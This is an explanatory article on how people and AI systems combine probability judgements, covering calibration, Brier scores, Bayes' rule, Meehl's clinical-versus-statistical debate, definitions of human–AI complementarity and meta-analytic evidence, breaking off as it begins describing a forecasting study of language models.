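# When People and AI Judge Probabilities Better Together: Information, Interfaces, Training and Authority

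## Probability judgements and how they are scored

In human–AI probability judgement, a person and a computer program both contribute to an estimate of how likely an uncertain event is. For example, a radiologist may examine a chest X-ray while a program displays a 40% chance of pneumonia. The radiologist also forms an opinion of the image, may know something about the patient, and has to decide on a diagnosis. Election forecasters and parole boards face similar tasks. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science study when the pair is more accurate than either one alone, which they call complementarity. Their work uses older methods for stating and scoring probabilities.

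A probability judgement is a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, that expresses how likely a statement is to be true. If a program reads a chest X-ray and gives a 40% probability of pneumonia, that patient's outcome cannot prove the number right or wrong, because the patient either has pneumonia or does not. The number is best read as a claim about a group. If the program gives 40% to a great many X-rays, about 40 in every 100 of those patients should have pneumonia.

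### From a probability to a decision

A doctor who uses a probability to decide whether to treat a patient needs a decision threshold, the probability at which treatment starts. The choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a program that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10%. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, which is reasonable if the benefit of operating on a cancer is nine times the harm of operating on a benign tumour. In general, a threshold t fits when t/(1 − t) equals the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the benefit of treating a sick one. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable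 range for the ovarian operation at anywhere from 5% to 40%, so two surgeons can agree on the probability and still choose different operations.

Manufacturers of commercial chest X-ray software often choose the cutoff for reporting a finding. In the hospital study *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, the program hChestXR scored each finding from 1 to 100 and called anything above 50 positive. The researchers had no access to scores of 50 or below, so they could not check how well the scores matched reality. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* tested the program Lunit INSIGHT, which displays findings that score above 15%, on children's X-rays. Lunit INSIGHT would therefore show a finding scored 40 that hChestXR would leave out, though a 40 may not mean the same thing on both scales.

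Thresholds also make products harder to compare. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, ran two programs on 1,707 radiographs at the makers' default settings. One had higher sensitivity for fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, meaning that it flagged more of the abnormalities that were there, while the other had higher specificity, meaning that it gave fewer false alarms. A lower threshold in the first program can produce that pattern even if the two programs are equally good.

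### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When judgements are well calibrated, about 30% of the cases given 30% turn out positive. Discrimination is the ability to give higher numbers to people who have the condition than to people who do not. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher number than a randomly chosen person without it. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

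Suppose that six of twenty patients have pneumonia and that three doctors, Anna, Ben and Clara, give a probability for each patient.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% for all twenty | perfect | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| Ben | 90% for the six sick patients, 60% for the fourteen healthy ones | far too high | 1.00 | 0.255 |
| Clara | 50% for ten patients (five sick), 10% for the other ten (one sick) | perfect | 0.74 | 0.170 |

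Anna's probabilities are perfectly calibrated but don't help decide whom to treat. Ben ranks every sick patient above every healthy one, but anyone who took the numbers at face value would treat all twenty. Ben's error is easier to correct. A statistician with a record of past cases can learn that Ben's 90% means "sick" and Ben's 60% means "healthy", and relabel the numbers accordingly. Relabelling can't help Anna, whose probabilities don't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

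The AUROC cannot detect Ben's fault because it depends only on rank order. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian program by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

### The Brier score

The last column of the table gives the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

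Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a radiologist's program gives a 40% chance of pneumonia to a patient who has it, which scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. It gives 10% to a patient who does not have it, which scores 0.01, and 80% to another who does, which scores 0.04. The average is about 0.137. Always answering 50% would score exactly 0.25.

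The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters cannot expect to do better by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. If a patient's true risk is 40%, a forecaster who says 40% has an expected penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for one who says 50% and 0.49 for one who says 90%. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that misstating a risk adds the square of the error to the expected penalty, so small errors add very little and large ones add a lot.

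The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts, a result that *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out. The score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution (how far the forecaster separates cases into groups with different outcomes), plus a term that depends only on how common the event is. With six sick patients in twenty, that last term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster. Anna's score is 0 − 0 + 0.21. Clara's is 0 − 0.04 + 0.21, which is 0.04 lower because of how Clara sorted the patients. Ben has the largest possible resolution, 0.21, but an even larger calibration error, 0.255.

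Raw Brier scores can mislead because they depend partly on how common the event is. If one patient in ten has a condition, a doctor who gives everyone a 10% risk scores 0.09, which looks excellent but reflects no skill. Hoessly simulated two groups of patients with different underlying risks. A model that gave every patient's exact risk in one group had a median score of 0.168, while a model that overstated every risk by ten percentage points in the other had a better median, 0.064. Brier scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing forecasters who judged the same cases.

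### Base rates, Bayes' rule and likelihood ratios

The base rate, or prevalence, of a condition is how common it is before anyone looks at the evidence. People are bad at taking it into account. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 American primary care practitioners about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease was 95%, but the correct answer is about 2%.

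Counting people gives the right answer. Out of 1,000 patients, one is sick and tests positive. Of the 999 healthy patients, about 50 (5%) also test positive. So one of the roughly 51 patients who test positive is sick, a probability of about 2%.

Bayes' rule does the same calculation with odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

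The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the condition is present than if it is absent. Here it is 100% divided by 5%, or 20. Multiplying the odds before the test, 1 to 999, by 20 gives odds of 20 to 999 after it, which is again a probability of about 2%.

Morgan and colleagues took from the literature likelihood ratios of 2.57 for a chest X-ray that shows pneumonia and 0.33 for one that does not. One of their scenarios was a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds on one side. They put this patient's chance of pneumonia before any X-ray at 25–42%. Starting from 30%, the odds are 3 to 7, or 0.43. A positive X-ray raises the odds to 1.10, a probability of 52%, and a negative one lowers them to 0.14, or 12%, so neither result settles the diagnosis.

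The practitioners' median estimate was 80% before the X-ray, 95% after a positive one and 50% after a negative one. Most of the error was in the starting estimate, because anyone who starts at 80% and applies the correct likelihood ratio for a positive X-ray still ends at 91%. These errors would affect treatment, since 72.5% of the practitioners said they would prescribe antibiotics even after a negative X-ray. These were written scenarios, more than half of the respondents were still in residency, and a doctor might defend a higher starting estimate for a patient that ill. But the estimates were also too high for breast cancer, cardiac ischemia and urinary infection, and *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found the same tendency among 414 doctors in Istanbul.

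### Two kinds of machine probability

The 40% on the radiologist's screen can come from two very different sources. One is a classifier, a program that developers train on thousands of past cases with known answers, such as X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". It estimates how often the label was positive among cases that looked like this one. Developers can compare its estimates with actual outcomes and correct them.

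That correction reflects the base rate of the training cases. In *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a tool that estimates antibiotic resistance before laboratory cultures are ready, a hospital can enter its local rate, and the software shifts each prediction without changing the likelihood ratio. Similarly, if 30% of the training patients had pneumonia, an output of 40% implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have pneumonia, the same X-ray then supports a probability of about 15%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) showed across 30 medical imaging tasks that calibration, decision thresholds and performance figures can all go wrong when prevalence changes between development and use.

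The shift is only valid if the disease looks the same in both places, and sometimes the strength of the evidence changes with the patients. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used patients' earlier discharge summaries to estimate the risk of each finding before the X-ray. Their classifiers tended to discriminate worse among patients whose notes already pointed to high risk, who are often the ones doctors most want help with. They could not rule out that these patients' X-rays are harder to read.

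The other source is a large language model, a system that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then tune to follow instructions. If a user asks it for the chance of pneumonia, it may answer "40%", a number it generates as text. The model also assigns a probability to every word it might write next, but this measures how likely the text is to follow, not how likely the disease is. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* has the subtitle "Next-word probability is not pre-test probability".

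Studies disagree about which of the two signals is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the ranking could change with the method of measurement even when the answers stayed the same. Users see only the stated number, which can change with the wording of the question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that tuning a model to follow instructions damages calibration even while accuracy improves. They checked nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none. Stated confidence also tends to cluster. Xiong and colleagues (2024, cited in *Hearsay or Fact?*, 2026) found that it fell mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly in multiples of five.

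Much of this research concerns a model's confidence that its own answer is correct, whereas forecasting calls for the probability of an event in the world. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, gave four language models a question, a date and the rules for deciding the outcome, took one probability from each reply, and scored the probabilities with the Brier score. The paper opens with the example of a cut in American interest rates, which has a 70% chance according to a prediction market and a 55% chance according to a model. Scoring a language model in the same way as any other forecaster tests how accurate its probabilities are.

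### Meehl's comparison and the broken leg

Psychologists were debating whether people or formulas predict better long before either kind of program existed. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared how well trained clinicians and statistical rules predict human behaviour when both have the same information and there are few possible outcomes. Grove and Meehl later described the statistical approach as a formal method, such as an equation or an actuarial table, and the clinical approach as an informal one, carried out "in the head".

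Statistical formulas have usually predicted outcomes at least as well as expert judgement. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a 1928 study of about 1,000 men who came before the Illinois parole board. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each man by counting how many of 21 favourable factors applied to him. Of the men this score marked as safe to release, 86% kept to their parole, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists, who could skip hard cases by answering "uncertain". Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Across 136 comparisons that Grove and colleagues collected in 2000, the mechanical method was clearly better in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and the clinician was clearly better in fewer than 6%.

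Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition. Among people with identical data, the best forecast for each person under the Brier score is the share of the group for whom the event happens. A clinician who sees the same data and is scored on average can match that statistic but not beat it. This argument assumes ideal statistics, but real ones come from limited and incomplete records, and Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades although they lose their accuracy within years.

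It also stops applying once the person knows something that the table does not include. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly drop the forecast to almost zero. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, express both of Meehl's ideas as requirements on probabilities. The first is that the algorithm is right more often than the person, both when the condition being judged is present and when it is absent. The second is that in some cases the algorithm is wrong and the person is right. Both can hold at once, so a person who is less accurate overall may still have something to add.

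Meehl accepted that special cases like the broken leg exist, but he wanted to see the clinician's record at spotting them. Under the Brier score, false alarms can outweigh a correct exception. On the Friday of the broken leg, the table's 90% forecast receives a penalty of 0.81, while an informed forecast of 1% receives almost none. On an ordinary Friday, someone who imagines a special reason and cuts the forecast from 90% to 50% adds 0.16 to their expected penalty. Five such false alarms cancel nearly all of the gain from the real broken leg, and a sixth makes the person's expected total worse than the table's.

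## What counts as complementarity, and how often it is found

A person who forecasts worse than a machine overall may still have a relevant fact that the machine lacks, such as that the person whose behavior is being forecast has a broken leg. Researchers can test whether the two together forecast better than the machine alone, but the result depends on exactly what they compare.

### The definition

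Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, start from a set of cases whose outcomes eventually come to light and a loss, which is any number that grows with the size of the error, such as a count of wrong diagnoses or the Brier score. They work out the average loss L of the person alone, of the AI alone and of the two together. The pair achieves complementarity if

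L(pair) < min{L(person), L(AI)}

which means that it does better than the better of the two. Augmentation requires only that L(pair) < L(person).

Suppose a doctor and a program each estimate the probability of pneumonia in two patients, only the first of whom has it. The program gives 90% and 50%, and the doctor gives 50% and 10%. Each has a Brier score of 0.13, where lower is better. Averaging their estimates gives 70% and 30%, which scores 0.09 and beats both, because each was unsure about a different patient. Suppose instead that the doctor alone scores 0.20, the program alone 0.12, and the doctor with the program 0.15. This is augmentation, because the program improved the doctor's forecasts, but the program's forecasts alone would have been better.

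Hemmer and colleagues use 25 invented cases to show how much room for improvement a pair can have. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person 15, but both are wrong on only 5, so someone who always knew whose answer to take would make 5 errors. In their example the pair makes 9. It adopts the person's answer in 3 of the 8 cases where only the person was right, and through discussion it solves 3 of the 5 that both got wrong, but it also gets 2 wrong that the AI had right. The pair therefore makes 4 fewer errors than the AI alone, out of a possible reduction of 13.

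Augmentation is the natural measure where law or safety rules out leaving a decision to a machine, but it is a much weaker result than complementarity, and people sometimes confuse the two. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, notes that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems, and argues that this contradicts the "fundamental theorem of informatics". Charles Friedman's 2009 version of the theorem states only that a person with a computer does better than the same person without one, so an AI that outperforms both does not contradict it.

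### Hard cases

The definition compares the pair with the AI as it was set up, so the person can get credit for making up for a bad setting. The ovarian tumour program's 10% threshold treats a missed cancer as nine times as harmful as an unnecessary operation. Suppose a hospital installs the program with a threshold of 50% instead. Among 100 women, 20 of whom have cancer, the program misses 8 cancers and recommends 4 unnecessary operations, a loss of 8 × 9 + 4 = 76. Surgeons working alone have a loss of 60. Surgeons who see the program's recommendations miss 3 cancers and perform 20 unnecessary operations, a loss of 47, so the pair achieves complementarity. But at the 10% threshold, the program alone might miss 1 cancer and recommend 24 unnecessary operations, a loss of only 33.

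A fair test therefore requires setting the AI's threshold to fit the harms of its errors, or recalibrating its probabilities on past cases, before comparing it with anyone. The uncorrected comparison is still useful to a hospital that cannot change the manufacturer's cutoff, because it shows that the hospital's surgeons improve on this product. That advantage could vanish with the next software update.

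A pair that is exactly as accurate as the better of the two, but slower, fails the definition, which demands a strictly lower loss. It is harder to judge a pair that is slightly more accurate and much slower. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose subtracting the cost of working together:

net gain = min{L(person), L(AI)} − L(pair) − λ × cost

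Here λ is the smallest improvement that an institution will accept for each unit of cost. Suppose the AI alone has a Brier score of 0.170, the AI and doctor together have 0.160, and the doctor's review takes three minutes per case. The review improves the score by 0.010. A clinic that wants at least 0.005 for each minute needs 0.015, so it should drop the review. A clinic that accepts 0.002 for each minute needs only 0.006, so it should keep it. Both decisions are correct given each clinic's λ, which is why Ferrario and colleagues want anyone who claims worthwhile complementarity to state the λ they used.

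Saving time can also count in the pair's favour. In a randomised trial described in Qian (2026), *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, staff using AI to check whether cancer patients were eligible for clinical trials matched the accuracy of manual chart review and took much less time. That gives the hospital a good reason to use the system, even without a gain in accuracy.

Finally, a person and an AI together can make fewer errors than the AI alone but do worse on the cases that matter most. Suppose 10 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung that needs immediate treatment. The AI alone misses 1 of these and makes 60 errors on the other 990 X-rays. Doctors using the AI miss 4 and make 40 errors on the others. The doctors with the AI make fewer errors in total, 44 compared with 61. But if missing a collapsed lung does as much harm as 20 errors on the other X-rays, their errors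 do as much harm as 120 of those errors, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that in radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth including people who are less accurate on average if they prevent some rare and very costly errors. It suggests weighting each kind of error by its expected cost. Similarly, Ferrario and colleagues worry that an overall gain can conceal a loss for one group of patients. A claim of complementarity therefore always depends on the set of cases and the loss function, and researchers should choose both before they see the results.

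### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues also produced the standard estimate of how often pairs succeed. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in which a person and an AI worked on a task together. They included a paper only if it reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to show how much the scores varied. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many experiments tried several set-ups or took several measurements.

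The experiments measured accuracy, error, quality and other things, so the comparisons needed a common unit. Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

g = J × (average of pair − average of baseline) / standard deviation

J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If accuracy in an experiment has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored about 2.3 points below the baseline. Whether 2.3 points matter depends on the task.

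The baseline in this table is the better of the two working alone, so a positive number means complementarity:

| Comparisons | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

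The pair's average was +0.64 relative to the person alone, so the AI helped people on average. But the pair still did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

In deciding tasks, which made up about 85% of the comparisons, participants chose from a fixed set of options, as a doctor does when calling an X-ray positive or negative. In creating tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creating tasks, and the confidence interval for them includes zero. The evidence that combining people and AI works better for creating tasks than for deciding tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces complementarity in creating tasks.

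The gap is much wider when results are split by whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface for different tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, which matters because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed.

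Arithmetic also explains part of the split. If the person's and the AI's errors on the hotel reviews were independent, the AI would be right in about 69% of their disagreements, so a person who overruled it without a good way of picking the exceptions would usually lose accuracy. The split compares different experiments, so other differences between the tasks may contribute too.

The average of −0.23 is a poor predictor of the result in any particular clinic. Almost all of the variation between results (97.7%) was due to something other than chance in sampling participants, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explained only some of it. Some experiments recruited doctors and others crowdworkers, and some measured accuracy on as few as 15 images. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

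Most of the experiments gave participants no way to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the same 74 papers and found that a typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers had been right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. The average g was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was larger among experiments that showed explanations, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study had assigned feedback at random, and only 24 comparisons combined feedback with explanations, so these results are a good reason to run experiments that do assign it at random, but weak evidence of how those would turn out.

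### Evidence since 2023

Most of the AI in those experiments was of an older kind trained for a single task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers, and the analysis updates itself as new papers appear. The first published run covers 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the second figure is −0.20.

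The automated method is new, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system from a different developer agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. A more serious weakness is that only 54 of the 451 experiments that compared the pair with the person alone also tested the AI alone. Most research on working with generative AI therefore cannot establish whether complementarity occurred.

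Health care shows a similar pattern. In 2025 Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Qian reports that AI generally improved the clinicians' performance, but that the teams beat both clinician and AI less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it, Qian adds. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the teams did no better than the AI alone. This is milder than the average loss in the general meta-analyses, but it gives a hospital no gain in accuracy to offset the clinicians' time.

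*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies in which 498 physicians made 7,274 case evaluations. Physicians diagnosed more accurately with a language model than without one, with a g of 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29). Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports an update covering 42 studies up to June 2026, with a similar g of 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27), though most of the trials were preprints or took place in simulated settings. Both estimates are well under half the size of the general estimates, and they measure only augmentation, the gain over physicians working alone.

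*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies of clinicians reading scans with and without AI. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 0.66 to 0.79 and their specificity from 0.82 to 0.87, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant. A randomised study of 227 radiologists, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, found no average gain. Most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits for human–AI teams, but researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes.

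In an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians alone, having physicians correct it is likely to make care worse. Medical Economics reports that they rely on the split by strength in the 2024 meta-analysis and on the 52 health-care studies. They also cite a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. If results like these hold up in clinics, diagnosis belongs in the table's "AI stronger" row, where human-AI pairs did worst. They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them also have a commercial interest, as Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

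The essay's comparison with chess shows a weakness in the argument. For some years after computers overtook the best players, a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but by 2017 that advantage had gone. In chess, however, the person and the computer both see the whole board, so neither has information about the position that the other lacks. A physician may know something the AI doesn't from speaking to the patient, reading an old letter or noticing a change since last week, and we can't infer the value of that knowledge from the chess result.

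### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

Ferrario and colleagues think that researchers have been using complementarity for the wrong purpose. Nobody can observe it while making a decision, because it depends on later outcomes. It is also purely relative, so an unskilled person and a poor AI can achieve it by doing slightly less badly together than either does alone. No pair can achieve it with an AI that never errs, even though a person who accepts all of that AI's answers will always be right.

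Ferrario and colleagues propose treating complementarity as evidence that a procedure for consulting an AI is reliable. They start from reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They apply this to the whole procedure by which a person consults an AI and reaches an answer, so a patient is justified in accepting the answer if the procedure is reliable for that kind of question. A record of complementarity counts in the procedure's favour because it suggests that either the person or the AI alone would have done worse. This evidence is fallible and has to be considered alongside other signs of reliability, such as validation on the relevant patients, a threshold that reflects which errors are acceptable, training, and monitoring after each software update.

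Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings with the help of a reliable program. The two usually agree, so working together adds little accuracy, and every extra check takes time that the examiner must later account for in court. The laboratory's procedure can still be trustworthy, because it uses the program only under conditions in which it has been tested and has colleagues review the work. On this view, a procedure may be reliable even if researchers find no complementarity, and it still needs checking if they find it once. Researchers should report how large the gain was, whether it lasted and what resources it required. Ferrario and colleagues also advise regulators against making complementarity a legal requirement, since institutions would then work towards a narrow score and neglect everything else that makes a procedure dependable.

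This helps the patient decide whether to believe the result, but the hospital has to decide whether to keep the doctor in the procedure at all. If the AI alone would make fewer serious errors at lower cost, the doctor and the AI are not the better choice just because they are reliable together. The difference in loss between the two options, weighted by harm, still matters for the hospital's decision, and a long list of reassuring signs could help an institution avoid that comparison.

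### The argument for keeping a person in the judgement

A case for the doctor that rests on accuracy needs four premises:

1. The person knows something relevant that the machine does not.
2. That knowledge survives seeing the machine's output.
3. The person, or whoever combines the two judgements, gives each the right weight.
4. The person has the skill and the authority to act on the result.

Suppose that a program gives a 40% chance of pneumonia because of a shadow on an X-ray, but the doctor saw the same shadow two years ago, after the patient had an operation. The doctor may see the 40%, start looking for signs of infection and never think of the old X-ray, so the program's estimate goes uncorrected. Or the doctor may remember the old X-ray but correct too far, cutting the estimate to 1% when 15% would be right. Or the doctor may settle on 15% but prescribe antibiotics anyway, because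 departing from the program's output means filling in a form and ten patients are waiting.

The premises also have to hold across all the doctor's cases, not just the memorable ones, because, as with Meehl's Friday forecasts, a few imagined exceptions can cancel the gain from a real one. The doctor has to accept the program's advice when it is right as well as reject it when it is wrong. A person may be involved in the decision for other reasons, such as legal responsibility or the patient's wishes, but those reasons do not make the forecast more accurate. The next sections test the four premises, beginning with what each side knows that the other does not.

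## Information that one side has and the other lacks

Comparing the accuracy of a person and a machine cannot show whether the person knows something relevant that the machine lacks. The less accurate of the two may still have something to add, and a very accurate program may give a radiologist nothing beyond what the radiologist has already seen on the same X-ray.

### The marginal value of a source

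Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, measure what a source contributes to someone who already has another one. They call this its marginal value. For a doctor who joins a program, it is

marginal value = lowest loss with the program's output alone − lowest loss with both

Here "lowest" assumes that someone uses the information as well as possible. The marginal value is never negative, because a perfect user can ignore a useless source. Swapping the doctor and the program yields the program's marginal value to the doctor, which is usually different.

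A source that is almost worthless alone can be very valuable when combined with another. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a doctor and a program each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag has a likelihood ratio of 70, which raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, probably too low to start treatment. If the two make their errors independently, a second flag multiplies the odds by 70 again and raises the probability to 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on an X-ray, the second leaves the probability near 6.5%.

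A source can also be far more accurate than the one already available and still add no information. Ben, one of the three doctors in the first section, gave every sick patient a 90% probability of illness and every healthy patient 60%, for a Brier score of 0.255. A program that changed his 90% to 100% and his 60% to 0% would get a perfect score of 0. Its marginal value would still be zero, because anyone with a record of Ben's past cases could make the same correction without it.

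In most real cases, the person's information and the AI's partly overlap. Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of equally reliable clues, of which the person has some and the AI has some. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Suppose each has ten clues and they share five. The AI gives the person a single number that blends its five new clues with the five shared ones, and by the paper's formula that number is worth only about 3.3 new clues. A person who doesn't notice the overlap does even worse, because they count the shared clues twice. If a better AI draws more clues from the same pool, the overlap stays about the same. It changes when the AI gets a new kind of information, such as readings from a new sensor.

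Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested whether marginal value predicts how much an AI helps people. They asked 421 online participants to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them with meaningless labels. One AI used all six features, with added noise to limit its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The two AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first could in theory reduce people's errors by 4.6 percentage points and the second by only 2.0.

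Participants' errors fell by 6.2 points with the first AI and 6.0 with the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger, 6.9 points against 5.3, when the screen highlighted the features where the AI could add information. A source's marginal value is the most it can add beyond good use of one's own information, and people may get little of that value unless the screen points them to it.

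### Disagreement and error

For forecasts scored with the Brier score, a simple formula gives what a second source can add. Tiwari and colleagues separate two quantities. The replacement advantage is how much the Brier score would fall if the second source replaced the existing forecast. The combination value is how much it would fall if the two were mixed in the best proportion.

Call the forecast at hand g, the second source f and the outcome y. The disagreement is d = f − g, and the error of the forecast at hand is e = g − y. A pool that puts weight λ on the second source gives the probability g + λd, so its error is e + λd. Its Brier score is the average of the squared error:

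E[(e + λd)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]

The first term is the Brier score of the forecast at hand. The other two form a parabola in λ, which is lowest at

λ = −E[de] / E[d²]

and at that point the Brier score has fallen by

combination value = E[de]² / E[d²]

The result depends on how disagreement relates to error. If the second source tends to be higher where the forecast at hand is too low, and lower where it is too high, then E[de] is negative and the second source should get a positive weight. If E[de] is zero, the second source doesn't improve a pool of this kind, however often it disagrees. If E[de] is positive, the best pool moves the forecast away from the second source's answer.

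Suppose a crowd and a language model forecast the same four questions:

| Question | Outcome | Crowd (g) | Model (f) | d | e | d × e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 |

The crowd scores 0.190 and the model 0.248, so the model's replacement advantage is negative. The average of d × e is −0.05 and the average of d² is 0.1575. The best weight on the model is therefore 0.05/0.1575, or 0.32, and pooling at that weight improves on the crowd's score by 0.0025/0.1575, or 0.016. The pooled forecasts are 0.64, 0.74, 0.30 and 0.36, which score 0.174.

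The pool does worse than the crowd on the first three questions but makes up for it on the fourth, where the crowd was badly wrong and the model leaned the right way. If the fourth event had not happened, the best weight would have been −0.48. Four questions are far too few to learn a weight from, and this weight was also chosen using outcomes that no forecaster would have known in advance.

The formula also credits the second source with correcting a fault that the first forecaster could have fixed alone, as when the program corrected Ben's numbers. A fair test recalibrates the first forecast before measuring what the second source adds.

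### What weak models added to markets and crowds

Tiwari and colleagues ran that test on 4,974 questions with known outcomes. Prediction markets supplied the outside forecast for 2,941 of them, forecasting crowds for 1,513 and statistical models for the other 520. Four openly available language models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, forecast the same questions without seeing the outside forecast or searching the web.

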